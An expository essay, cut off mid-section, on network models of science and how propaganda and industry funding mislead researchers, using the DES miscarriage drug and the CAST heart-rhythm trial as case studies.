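# Propaganda and industry influence in network models of science: how selected true evidence misleads

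## How a scientific community is modelled as a network of learners

A network model of science is a computer simulation of researchers who test rival options, tell some of their colleagues what they found, and revise their beliefs. Since 2015 philosophers of science have used such models to study a kind of deception in which an audience ends up with a false belief even though all the data it has seen are real. A treatment that is slightly better than its rival will still do worse in some honest trials by chance, and a person who hears mostly about those trials will probably conclude that it is worse.

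The models of propaganda add a company or a propagandist to an older simulation that contains only scientists. The older simulation is an agent-based model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) defines such models as simulating the behaviour of individuals to study what emerges at the level of the community. The scientists in the older simulation are honest, but they sometimes reach wrong conclusions even without a company or propagandist.

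### Two options, one of them uncertain

Suppose doctors have an old treatment, A, which works half the time, and a new one, B, whose success rate nobody knows. A doctor can learn about B only by using it, and every patient who gets B goes without A. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the slang for slot machines, because a gambler facing two arms can find out which pays better only by pulling them.

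Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, set the problem up as follows. A succeeds with probability 0.5, and everyone knows it. B is in fact a little better, with a success rate p_B = 0.5 + epsilon, where epsilon is a small margin. The scientists know the size of the margin but not its direction, so they think that B succeeds either at the rate 0.5 + epsilon or at the rate 0.5 − epsilon. Each scientist has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is the better option. A scientist with a credence of 0.7 thinks there is a 70% chance that B is better. The program hands out these credences at random at the start, and then runs the same round again and again:

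1. Each scientist uses the option she favours, which is B if her credence is above 0.5 and A if it is below.
2. She tries that option n times and counts the successes.
3. She shares the count with her neighbours in the network and hears theirs.
4. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule on everything she has heard, her own result included.

The run stops when every scientist favours A, or when all of them are so sure of B (a credence of 0.99, say) that they will almost certainly never switch to A.

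Each scientist hears the same colleagues throughout a run. In a cycle, the K scientists form a ring and each hears two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with a central member linked to all the others. In a complete network, everyone hears everyone else.

### What one study does to a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A credence of 0.75 that B is better is the same thing as odds of 3 to 1. To update, a scientist multiplies her odds by the probability of the result if B is better, divided by its probability if B is worse. With only two possible success rates for B, most of the terms cancel, and s successes in n trials of B give:

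new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + epsilon)/(0.5 − epsilon))^(2s − n)

The exponent 2s − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures, so a study with equal numbers of each changes nobody's beliefs.

If p_B = 0.55 and n = 10, a scientist who starts with a credence of 0.55 has odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, which is also the value of the fraction in the formula. If she sees 6 successes, the exponent is 2 and her odds grow by a factor of 1.49, to 1.83, which is a credence of about 0.65. If she sees 4, the exponent is −2 and her odds shrink by a factor of 0.67, to 0.82, which is a credence of 0.45. She now favours A, so she will not test B in the next round.

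The second outcome is fairly common. When B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies produce 4 successes or fewer. Each of these is a spurious result, meaning a real, honestly obtained result that by chance points to the worse option. The share of spurious results falls to about 13% in studies with 100 trials and to less than one in a thousand in studies with 1,000.

Because the factors multiply, one study with 6 successes and one with 4 cancel exactly, in either order. Over many studies, the good results outnumber the spurious ones and the odds increasingly favour the truth, provided the scientist hears about all of the studies or a fair sample. A propagandist who passed on only the studies with 4 successes would cut the odds by a third each time.

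### How honest scientists lose the better option

Trials of A provide no evidence about B. So if every scientist's credence that B is better falls below 0.5, they all stop testing B and the group stays with A, even if B is better. The group can't get stuck on B in the same way. If A is better, some scientists may keep testing B for a while, but the bad results eventually lead them all to choose A.

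In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example of how researchers can abandon a better treatment. Four medical researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. The two who lean towards it try it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies everyone's odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. Once all four have heard both results, their credences are about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below 0.5, so nobody will try the treatment again, although it is in fact better. If the treatment is better, the chance that both results are discouraging is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

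If the most confident researcher had heard only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have carried on testing. Another round of trials might then have corrected the mistake. Her colleague's data were accurate and relevant, and she was right by Bayes' rule to take them into account, but they harmed the group by leading her to stop.

Zollman took the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who studied how people adopt technologies such as new crops. In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) proved that in a connected society, where a chain of neighbours joins any two members, everybody gets the same payoff in the long run. If one option is better than the other, everybody therefore ends up choosing the same one, though not necessarily the better one. In a finite group there is always some chance that B fails often enough early on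 to discourage even its strongest supporter.

More surprisingly, adding links can create this danger where there was none. In the working-paper version of *Learning from Neighbors*, Bala and Goyal (1996) imagine an infinite line of people, each of whom sees the person on either side. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of B and tries it once. This society learns the truth with probability 1, because people far apart on the line see separate evidence and some of them will be lucky enough to keep trying B. Bala and Goyal then add a "Royal Family" of five people whom everyone can see. If all five fail on their first try, each onlooker sees five failures against at most three successes nearby and switches to A, so no one tries B again, even though it is the better option. With p_B = 0.55 and all the starting credences between 0.5 and just under 0.6, the chance of this is 0.45^5, a little under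 2%.

These agents always choose what looks best at the moment, and they learn only from their neighbours' results, not from what their neighbours choose to test. This may partly explain why they can fail to learn, but Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) found that agents who act strategically can also fail in some equilibria (stable combinations of strategies) when the network contains a royal family.

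### Sparse networks are slower and more often right

Bala and Goyal's example depends on an infinite population and combines the effect of having more links with the effect of distributing them very unequally. Zollman's 2007 paper separates the two effects by simulating small groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. The cycle settled on the better option most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest to settle and the cycle was the slowest.

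He then tried every possible network of three to six members. Among the six-member networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that actually exist, and denser networks did worse. How unequally the links were spread made no difference. On this evidence, the royals do harm because they add so many links, and spreading the same number of links evenly would not help.

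Zollman's explanation is that in a dense network, unlucky results reach everyone at once. He compared the complete six-member network with the most reliable six-member network. After a round of disappointing results for B, four times as many people switched options in the complete network. When only one member was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. In a sparse network, a few people have not yet seen the disappointing results, so they keep producing data that can later persuade the others to return to B.

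In 2010 Zollman repeated the exercise with agents who consider every possible success rate for B, instead of only two, and found the same pattern. He also found a second way to keep both options under study: giving the scientists extreme starting beliefs that take a lot of evidence to shift. He argued that the group needs "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough to protect a good option and then goes away. In a passage that the online glossary Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* reproduces, he warns that sparse links and extreme beliefs together make the disagreement too stable and leave the group worse off than either would alone.

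### The effect holds only for hard problems

Zollman set p_B at 0.501 and n at 1,000. At those values, about 46% of honest thousand-trial studies show fewer than 500 successes, so B's advantage is almost invisible in any single study.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reruns the simulations over a much wider range of settings, with p_B from 0.501 to 0.7, groups of 4 to 100 scientists, and n from one trial per study into the thousands. It names the cycle's advantage over the complete network the "Zollman effect" and finds that it shrinks as p_B rises. For ten scientists and 1,000 trials per study, the advantage was under 2 percentage points at p_B = 0.51 and zero from 0.525 upwards. The share of spurious results also falls, to about 25% at 0.51 and 5% at 0.525, which is presumably why the cycle's protection against them stops helping.

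The number of scientists also matters. With p_B back at 0.501 and 100 scientists, those in the complete network reached the correct conclusion in 99.12% of runs, and those in the cycle did so in every run. But the complete network took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the cycle. Few research communities would accept taking about a hundred times as long to eliminate an error rate of less than 1%.

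Zollman claimed in 2007 that the ranking of the three networks stays the same at any setting. Strictly, he may be right, since Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse and could have missed a tiny effect. They found that the ranking makes a practical difference only when the options are close, the groups small and the studies small. They also point out that it would be odd to advise scientists to share less data in just those cases where data are scarce. They prefer other remedies, such as having researchers keep exploring an unpromising option, or setting stricter standards for how much evidence settles a question. Exploration can even reverse the ranking. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), agents sometimes try the option they think is worse, and when they do this often enough, complete networks beat cycles.

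So the case for sparse networks as a general policy looks weak. The mechanism behind it is more robust and matters more for the study of propaganda. Small margins and small studies produce many spurious results, which a propagandist needs.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real laboratories. Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, classes most such models as theoretical abstractions, useful mainly for exploring ideas. Rosenstock and colleagues are slightly more hopeful and describe "how-potentially" stories, processes that might occur in real communities and deserve a closer look. They add that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which model.

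### Laboratory tests of network learning

Experimenters can put people into artificial networks to test whether individuals reason as the simulated agents do and whether the group reaches the outcome the simulation predicts. Zollman reviews both kinds of test in the 2025 handbook chapter *Beliefs and Social Networks*.

The simulated scientists seem to reason better than real people do. In two experiments where members of a network pooled opinions they already held, many people followed the majority of their neighbours, especially when they knew little about the shape of the network. In another experiment, people failed to discount information that reached them more than once. None of these experiments used bandit problems, so they are only indirect evidence about the model, but they give no reason to think that real audiences handle evidence better than the simulated ones.

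The group-level results give Zollman more support. In several experiments, people did a "landscape search", looking for the highest payoff among many options, and limiting what they could see of each other's results sometimes helped the group. In one, by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), the less connected networks seemed to do better on the harder searches, which is also where the benefit appears in the simulations.

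Hofstra, Corten and Buskens (2015), in *Learning in social networks*, ran a laboratory test closer to the two-armed bandit and found the opposite pattern. People chose repeatedly between options of uncertain profitability and learned from their neighbours' outcomes as well as their own. People in denser networks made more profitable choices, and so did individuals with more links. This may not flatly contradict the Zollman effect. If the options were easy to tell apart, Rosenstock and colleagues would expect density to help, and the number of profitable choices depends on how fast a group learns as well as on whether it ends up right. Even so, the result means that the Zollman effect is not an established fact about human groups.

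Real people, unlike the simulated scientists, also have a reason to wait for somebody else to experiment. A person who tries an option that may be worse risks a worse result, while everyone who sees the result benefits from the information. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) observed that experimental economists had paid little attention to such situations, where the shared good is information.

In the 2025 chapter, Zollman says the field has consistently found that diversity helps with hard problems, but many other group-level predictions remain untested. This is partly because experimenters can rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people but would struggle to do so among ten thousand, so researchers still depend on simulations for questions at that scale.

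## The hormone drug DES: a company that never changes its mind

In Zollman's model, honest scientists can abandon a better treatment through bad luck, but none of them tries to mislead the others. *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds a drug company that promotes its own product regardless of the evidence. Its example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Trials in the early 1950s found that it did not work, yet some doctors kept giving it to pregnant women until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters.

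### DES before and after the trials

English chemists first made DES in 1938. It was cheap and came as a pill, and any company could sell it because nobody had patented it. It had more than 200 brand names, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1941, mainly for conditions involving low oestrogen, and in 1947 for preventing miscarriage (UChicago Medicine, *The DES saga*, 2018).

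Most support for the new use came from Olive Smith, a biochemist, and her husband George, a gynaecologist, of Boston. They believed that a shortage of hormones in the placenta caused many complications of pregnancy, and that DES could correct the shortage. *The Ticking Time Bomb* (Warsh, 2023) quotes their 1946 recommendation that all pregnant women take DES.

The Smiths had not given their comparison group a placebo. William Dieckmann of the University of Chicago objected that patients on a trial drug also receive more attentive care, which might explain the better results. He recruited for his own trial from all the women roughly 6 to 20 weeks pregnant who registered at a Chicago prenatal clinic in 1951 and 1952. About half got DES and half got placebo tablets, and a laboratory technician kept the code showing which was which. Dieckmann (1953), in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol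 during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, compared 840 women on DES with 806 on the placebo. The drug did not reduce miscarriages, premature births or deaths around the time of birth. Holman and Bruner count four randomised trials by 1954, with more than 2,000 women in total, none of which supported the drug.

Dieckmann's data were worse for DES than he realised. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), a reanalysis of his figures, found significantly more miscarriages, premature births and newborn deaths among the treated women. Bamigboye and Morris (2003) reviewed the trials in *Oestrogen supplementation, mainly diethylstilbestrol, for preventing miscarriages and other adverse pregnancy outcomes* and also found more miscarriages and premature births. Holman and Bruner list the extra miscarriages among the evidence available by 1954, but a doctor who read Dieckmann's paper when it came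 out would have learned only that DES did not help.

Prescribing fell after the trials, as the National Cancer Institute notes in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, but it did not stop. Holman and Bruner give a figure of roughly 100,000 prescriptions a year through the 1960s. Heinonen (1972), in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy*, used market research to estimate that 10,000 to 16,000 girls born each year in that decade had been exposed to DES in the womb. That implies 20,000 to 32,000 babies of both sexes a year, so the two figures are compatible if women typically had several prescriptions each.

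### Why doctors kept prescribing it

Holman and Bruner, who take most of their history from Diana Dutton's book *Worse than the Disease*, describe how the companies went on promoting DES throughout this period. Manufacturers supplied the information in the Physicians' Desk Reference, a drug guide that doctors received free and that more than half of busy doctors consulted daily in 1960. From 1947 until 1969 the guide listed DES as a treatment for threatened or repeated miscarriage and mentioned none of the contrary trials. Company salesmen, known as detailers, also visited doctors, and one company instructed them in a memo to keep repeating the message until doctors were sold on the drug and stayed sold. Some advertisements in medical journals recommended DES for "ALL pregnancies" and claimed that, combined with certain vitamins, it prevented miscarriage and premature labour 96% of the time.

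Holman and Bruner conclude, by ruling out other explanations, that the companies' promotion was the main reason doctors kept prescribing DES. The medical literature did not support the drug, and most experts had rejected it. Doctors' own experience should have counted against it too, since a lucky run of births might mislead one doctor but would not explain such widespread use.

There are other explanations, though. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter*, an article on the history of DES, attributes the neglect of the 1953 trial to the wide acceptance of the Smiths' hormone theory. Herbst (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, whose own research had exposed the cancer link, adds that Dieckmann studied healthy women while the Smiths studied high-risk patients. A doctor could therefore think that the Chicago result did not apply to the women she was treating. (It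 probably did, since the trial included some women with repeated miscarriages, and Dieckmann's team still found no benefit after adjusting the groups to match the Smiths'.)

Doctors were also under pressure to do something. Warsh quotes Bernard Hanley, a Los Angeles doctor, who said in 1958 that most of his colleagues would like to prescribe bed rest and sedation. Few had the courage, he said, because other doctors or the patient's family might criticise them. Hanley doubted that drugs helped, but he was giving his own patients DES. Promotion may well have strengthened all of these motives, but the history does not establish that it was the main reason doctors prescribed DES.

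### A company among the doctors

The doctors in Holman and Bruner's model choose between two drugs. One works 51% of the time, and the other, which the company sells, works 50%. The doctors know neither rate. Each doctor keeps a separate tally of successes and failures for each drug, from her own patients and her neighbours', and prescribes whichever drug has the higher success rate so far. If she has seen 5,566 successes in 10,000 uses of one drug and 10 in 20 of the other, she stays with the first, even though she knows very little about the second.

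The company reports to every doctor in the network. Holman and Bruner call it intransigently biased because it tests only its own drug and continues whatever the results. Its reports also overstate the drug's success rate. If the true rate is p, the company's results come from a distribution with a success rate of p + b, where b is the size of the bias. With b = 0.03, a drug that works half the time has an average success rate of 53% in the company's studies.

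Taken literally, these data are false. Holman and Bruner use the shift to represent the many subtle ways manufacturers bias their results. For example, a company could recruit patients who were likely to do well anyway and then report every outcome accurately. Holman and Bruner cite a review of manufacturer-funded trials of arthritis drugs in which the funder's product came out at least as good as its rival in all 56 comparisons.

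The Smiths' research shows that a study's design can have this effect even without a commercial motive. In the discussion of Dieckmann's paper, George Smith acknowledged that his and his wife's analyses had left out all the women who miscarried before the fetus could survive outside the womb. Early miscarriages therefore could not count against the drug, even if every birth in the Smiths' figures was real.

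But the model doesn't represent how a company selects patients or leaves out outcomes, so a company that invented three extra successes per hundred patients would have the same effect on the doctors. The model is therefore a borderline case of misleading without fabrication, and it can't show that real data alone can mislead. It also matches the DES history only loosely, because the companies in Holman and Bruner's account mostly advertised and left out contrary findings rather than running biased trials.

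### Why the doctors never settle on the better drug

Suppose all the doctors start with true beliefs and prescribe the better drug. Then only the company produces data on its own drug. Those data average 53%, while the doctors see 51% with the better drug. If the company keeps reporting indefinitely, its reports will eventually outweigh any amount of sound evidence a doctor had at the start, and she will switch to its drug.

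Her patients then give her unbiased data about the company's drug. If she is the only doctor testing it, the average of her results and the company's is (0.53 + 0.50)/2 = 0.515, which is still above 0.51. If two of her neighbours also switch, the average falls to (0.53 + 3 × 0.50)/4 = 0.5075. As these results accumulate, the drug starts to look worse than its rival and the doctors stop using it. The company is then the only source of data on its drug again, and the process starts over.

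Holman and Bruner conclude in the abstract of the published paper that the company prevents the community from *ever* converging to the truth. This is true for a fixed network as long as the bias is larger than the gap between the two drugs. With a bias of 0.005, the company's drug would appear to work 50.5% of the time, and the doctors could settle permanently on the better drug.

Holman and Bruner ran the simulation for 2,000 rounds and measured how often doctors used the better drug in the last 1,000. In the paper's accepted manuscript, six doctors in a wheel network used it 42% of the time, compared with 63% in the complete network. This is the reverse of the Zollman effect, in which fewer links make a group more reliable.

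A rough calculation, not in the paper, comes close to both figures. A doctor has to hear two honest studies of the company's drug for every study from the company before the drug looks no better than its rival, since (0.53 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 = 0.51. In a complete network, any two doctors can provide those studies for everyone, so the other four, or 67% of the group, can use the better drug.

On a wheel, the central doctor sees everyone's results and gets enough honest studies to stay with the better drug. Each of the other five relies on her own results and those of her two neighbours on the ring, so on average two of every three ring doctors have to be using the company's drug. That leaves about 44% of the six doctors on the better drug. The wheel does worse because doctors in different parts of the ring have to repeat the same debunking.

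More links therefore help, but even in the complete network, more than a third of prescriptions are for the worse drug. The doctors can never stop testing it because the company never stops promoting it.

### Letting doctors choose whom to trust

In a fixed network, a doctor has to take the company's results as seriously as a colleague's. Holman and Bruner's remedy is to let her adjust how much weight she gives each source. She keeps a score for every source, which starts somewhere between 0 and 100, and the weight w of a source is its share of her total score. When a source reports s successes in N patients:

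1. The doctor runs a t-test. This measures how far the reported success rate is from the rate she believes in, relative to the variation she would expect by chance. The result is a number, t.
2. She changes the source's score by a positive constant times (1.96 − |t|). The score rises if t is between −1.96 and 1.96 and falls otherwise. If her belief is correct and the source is honest, chance will push t outside that range only about one time in twenty.
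3. She adds the results to her tally in proportion to the weight of the source. If her tally for the drug stood at α successes and β failures, her new estimate of its success rate is (α + ws)/(α + β + wN).

With b = 0.08, doctors in a fixed network almost never come to prescribe the better drug. Six such doctors could not correct a bias of that size even if all of them tested the company's drug and shared their results with everyone, because the average would be (0.58 + 6 × 0.50)/7 = 0.511, still just above 0.51. Doctors who can adjust their weights prescribe the better drug 80% of the time. Often, they all end up ignoring the company and giving their colleagues roughly equal weight.

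A large bias is easier to defeat than a small one because the doctors can detect it. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that the company's drug works half the time. In a study of 100 patients, chance typically shifts the success rate by about 5 percentage points. A bias of 0.03 gives an average t of 0.6, so the company's reports look much like honest ones. A bias of 0.15 gives an average t of 3, and she quickly loses trust in the company.

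Larger studies also make a bias easier to detect. With a bias of 0.08, the average t is 1.6 in studies of 100 patients and 3.6 in studies of 500. In a fixed network, the company gains by exaggerating as much as it can. If the doctors can stop listening, its best strategy is a bias just large enough to make its drug look better but still small enough to pass the test.

This remedy can fail because the doctor compares each report with her own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the company has already convinced her that its drug works 58% of the time. When its next study shows 58%, she sees nothing unusual and trusts the company more. If a colleague then honestly reports 50% in a study of 500 patients, t is about −3.6, and she trusts the colleague less. Trusting sources that agree with you can also divide honest scientists into opposing camps. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, the damage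 is usually limited. In some runs, a minority of doctors keep listening to the company, but they also listen to their colleagues.

Doctors in the 1950s would have had trouble using this method against the promotion of DES. The Physicians' Desk Reference listed the drug's uses but left out the contrary trials, so it gave them no series of results to test. A doctor who already accepted the Smiths' theory would also have been surprised by Dieckmann's results, not by the advertisements.

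Holman and Bruner reject the idea that doctors need only pay more attention to published research. They argue that as doctors have come to rely on trials, companies have spent more of their marketing budgets on biased ones. Some critics want to ban companies from testing their own drugs. Holman and Bruner suggest a less drastic change: no longer treating all well-designed trials as equal regardless of who paid for them. NICE, the body that advises on treatments in Britain, considered giving industry-funded studies less weight but decided against it. Discounting all such studies equally would penalise honest companies along with biased ones. Under the t-test rule, doctors would still trust a company whose results matched what they saw in their own patients.

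## Heart-rhythm drugs: funding scientists who already get favourable results

A company can get favourable evidence without running biased trials itself, by finding independent scientists whose usual methods already make its drug look good and funding more of their work. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. Their example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats that American doctors prescribed widely in the 1980s, until a large trial found that two of them more than doubled the death rate among patients who had survived a heart attack.

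### Two ways of judging a heart drug

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are more likely to die suddenly. In 1979, Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed that suppressing the extra beats with drugs might prevent these deaths, but he warned that the drugs sometimes made irregular heartbeats worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether the patients lived.

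Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats, which takes days or weeks to find out, while a survival trial takes years and costs far more. Suppression of extra beats is a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters. A third group tested whether a drug could block a heart attack that the researchers induced electrically. These tests tended to give lower estimates of how well the drugs worked, so the same drug could look better or worse depending on who studied it.

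According to Holman and Bruner, companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers organised a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be unreasonably expensive, and another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients by risk. Researchers with other views attended, but none gave a talk on how to measure a drug's benefits.

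In the early 1980s, suppressing extra beats became the standard measure, even among researchers without industry money. The funded researchers published many papers, and some later wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels.

Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, so he does not seem to have changed his views for money. Winkle took industry money at first, but changed his mind after he noticed potentially deadly side effects. He began to test the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

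This is good evidence that companies chose scientists by their methods. It is weaker evidence that the companies' choices caused the method to spread, because counting extra beats was quick and cheap and might have become popular anyway. Marketing also helped sell the drugs. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes a large campaign in which advertisements in medical journals played down the risk that the drugs would cause irregular heartbeats.

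### The trial that counted deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored it, and 27 clinical centres began assigning patients to treatments in June 1987, according to Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. In the first stage, each patient tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. If a drug suppressed the extra beats, the researchers then randomly assigned the patient to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first stage, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%).

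So every patient in the second stage was a success by Morganroth's measure. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking either drug, 56 (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 (3.0%) taking the placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989 but continued with moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

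Maloney reports that drug manufacturers estimated more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke. If all of them had faced the same added risk as the trial's patients, about 9,000 would have died from it in ten months. Many had different heart problems from the trial's patients, so this is only a rough guide. Holman and Bruner cite a much larger estimate, of tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths, but it covers drugs for irregular heartbeats in general and a longer period.

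### How the model turns money into influence

Holman and Bruner built a model to check whether funding could produce this result without changing any scientist's behaviour. It has 20 researchers who choose between giving patients the drug and giving them nothing. Giving nothing is better, with a success rate of 0.5 against 0.45 for the drug. The researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in Zollman's model, but with these changes:

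1. Each researcher has her own method, which affects how successful each option appears. The program draws her success rate for the drug from a bell curve centred on 0.45, and her success rate for no drug from one centred on 0.5. The variance of these curves measures how diverse the methods are.
2. Researchers differ in output. Each starts with somewhere between 50 and 100 trials per round.
3. The company funds a researcher if the drug's success rate under her method is above 0.45 + T. With T = 0.03, she needs a method that shows the drug working more than 48% of the time. The money lets her run F extra trials per round, where F is 20 in some simulations and 100 in others.
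4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer takes her place. The newcomer has random beliefs and a random output, but she copies her method from an existing researcher. If researcher k runs E_k trials per round, the chance of copying her is E_k divided by the total for all the researchers the newcomer could copy.

The last rule comes from a standard model of evolution in small populations, with productive researchers in the role of organisms that leave more offspring.

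Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding significantly lowered the chance that the community settled on the better option, and more funding lowered it further. The pattern was generally the same in dense and sparse networks, so unlike the Zollman effect, it does not depend much on who talks to whom.

A simple calculation, not in the paper, shows why. Suppose the drug appears to work 52% of the time under one method and 43% under the other. Every researcher runs 75 trials, and the company pays for 100 more from each researcher who uses the favourable method.

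| Researchers using the favourable method | Their share of all trials | Drug's apparent success rate | Apparent success rate without company money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 44% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| 10 of 20 | 70% | 49.3% | 47.5% |
| 15 of 20 | 88% | 50.9% | 49.8% |

The favourable method's share of trials is also roughly the chance that a newcomer learns it. When a quarter of the researchers use the method, 44% of newcomers learn it, so its users gradually become more common. By the time 15 of the 20 researchers use it, the drug appears to work more often than giving nothing, which works half the time. Without the company's money, the drug would still appear slightly worse than giving nothing.

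### Why nobody has to be corrupt

Each researcher in this model uses the same method for her whole career and reports all her results unaltered, whatever funding she receives. The community changes because some researchers produce more evidence and train more successors than others.

The company needs researchers to disagree about methods. If every method showed the drug working 45% of the time, none would pass the 48% threshold and the company would have nobody to fund. The company also benefits if science rewards productivity. If newcomers chose their teachers regardless of output, the funded researchers' extra trials would still sway their colleagues, but the favourable method would not tend to spread. Holman and Bruner's simulations confirm that the company needs a diversity of methods. They support the claim about productivity only by argument, since they report no run in which newcomers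 ignore output.

Diversity of methods also did harm in their simulations when there was no company, because methods that favoured the drug could spread by luck. This complicates Zollman's advice to keep disagreement alive for a while, which came from a model where scientists disagreed about which option was better but all measured the options accurately. Michelini, Oso and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Impact of Misinterpreted Evidence on Scientific Inquiry*. They find that when scientists badly misinterpret evidence, exploring rival theories in parallel makes a wrong consensus more likely.

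The model is pessimistic in one respect, because its researchers can never discover that a method is misleading. The cardiologists eventually did, and many of those with industry funding helped to lead CAST.

Industrial selection is also a problem for a common view about business interests in science. The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that these interests can legitimately influence "external" decisions, such as which studies to fund, but not "internal" ones, such as how to assess the evidence. Korf and O'Connor point out in *Networks and Values* that the first kind of influence leads to the second, because funding changes which results a scientist sees, and those results shape how she judges the next hypothesis.

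The usual safeguards do little here. Official guidance on industry money tends to protect individual researchers' integrity, for instance by shielding whistle-blowers and guaranteeing the freedom to publish, but in the heart-drug case there was nothing for a whistle-blower to report. Giving industry-funded studies less weight, as Holman and Bruner proposed in 2015, would help only partly, because researchers without industry money had adopted the same outcome measure.

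### Independent grants can make things worse

To test whether more public funding would help, Holman and Bruner added a public agency called the NSF, after the US National Science Foundation, to the model and compared two grant policies. Under the merit policy, the NSF funds any researcher who runs more than 75 trials per round. The selective policy uses the same threshold but doesn't count trials that the company paid for.

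The merit policy made the community less likely to find the truth, while the selective policy made it significantly more likely to. The company's money paid for 20 extra trials for each funded researcher. Output before funding is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of the unfunded researchers pass the 75-trial threshold. Funded researchers pass if they started above 55, as 90% of them did.

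Suppose each public grant pays for 100 more trials (an illustrative figure). Before the grants, researchers with company money average 95 trials and the others 75, a ratio of 1.27. Under the merit policy, the averages rise to 185 and 125, and the ratio grows to 1.48. Under the selective policy, half of each group gets a grant, so the averages rise to 145 and 125 and the ratio falls to 1.16. The merit policy enlarges the company's advantage because the agency mistakes the effects of company money for talent.

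Something like this may have happened with the heart drugs, since many of the industry-funded researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health. But in CAST, a public agency decided which question needed an answer and paid for the expensive measure that companies had avoided. The agency in Holman and Bruner's model never chooses researchers by their methods, so the model can't show how well this approach would work as a general policy, though it seems at least as promising as the remedies they tested.

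The selective policy is hard to carry out because a funding agency would have to know which research had industry money behind it, and scientists often fail to disclose this, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many industry ties go undisclosed. The study examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Public records showed that 49% had at least one author whose recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft fell within the journal's disclosure period. A reader could have identified a tie from the article in only 20% of cases.

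### A company that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows exactly how favourable each researcher's method is. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that no real company knows this, and suspect that the assumption might be producing the bias. In their own model, the company has to find out by funding researchers and seeing what they report.

The model has 100 scientists and two hypotheses, one true and one that suits the company. Each scientist has a fixed probability of getting a result that supports the true hypothesis. These probabilities average 0.55, and their spread again measures the diversity of methods. Only funded scientists do research, but everyone hears the results. Each scientist starts with two random numbers between 0 and 1,000, one for each hypothesis. Every new result adds 1 to the number for the hypothesis it supports, and the scientist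 believes whichever hypothesis has the larger number.

The company uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. For each scientist it keeps an estimate of the value of funding her and another of the value of not funding her. It updates these estimates by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here, s is the scientist and a is the decision to fund her or not. The reward r is higher when her result suits the company, and the max term is the best value the company expects from its next decision. The learning rate α controls how much a new result changes the old estimate, and γ controls how much future rewards count.

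Half the time, the company ignores its estimates and chooses at random which scientists to fund. Without this randomness the company fails, because it would commit itself to scientists who happened to produce favourable results early on and would never discover others who suited it better.

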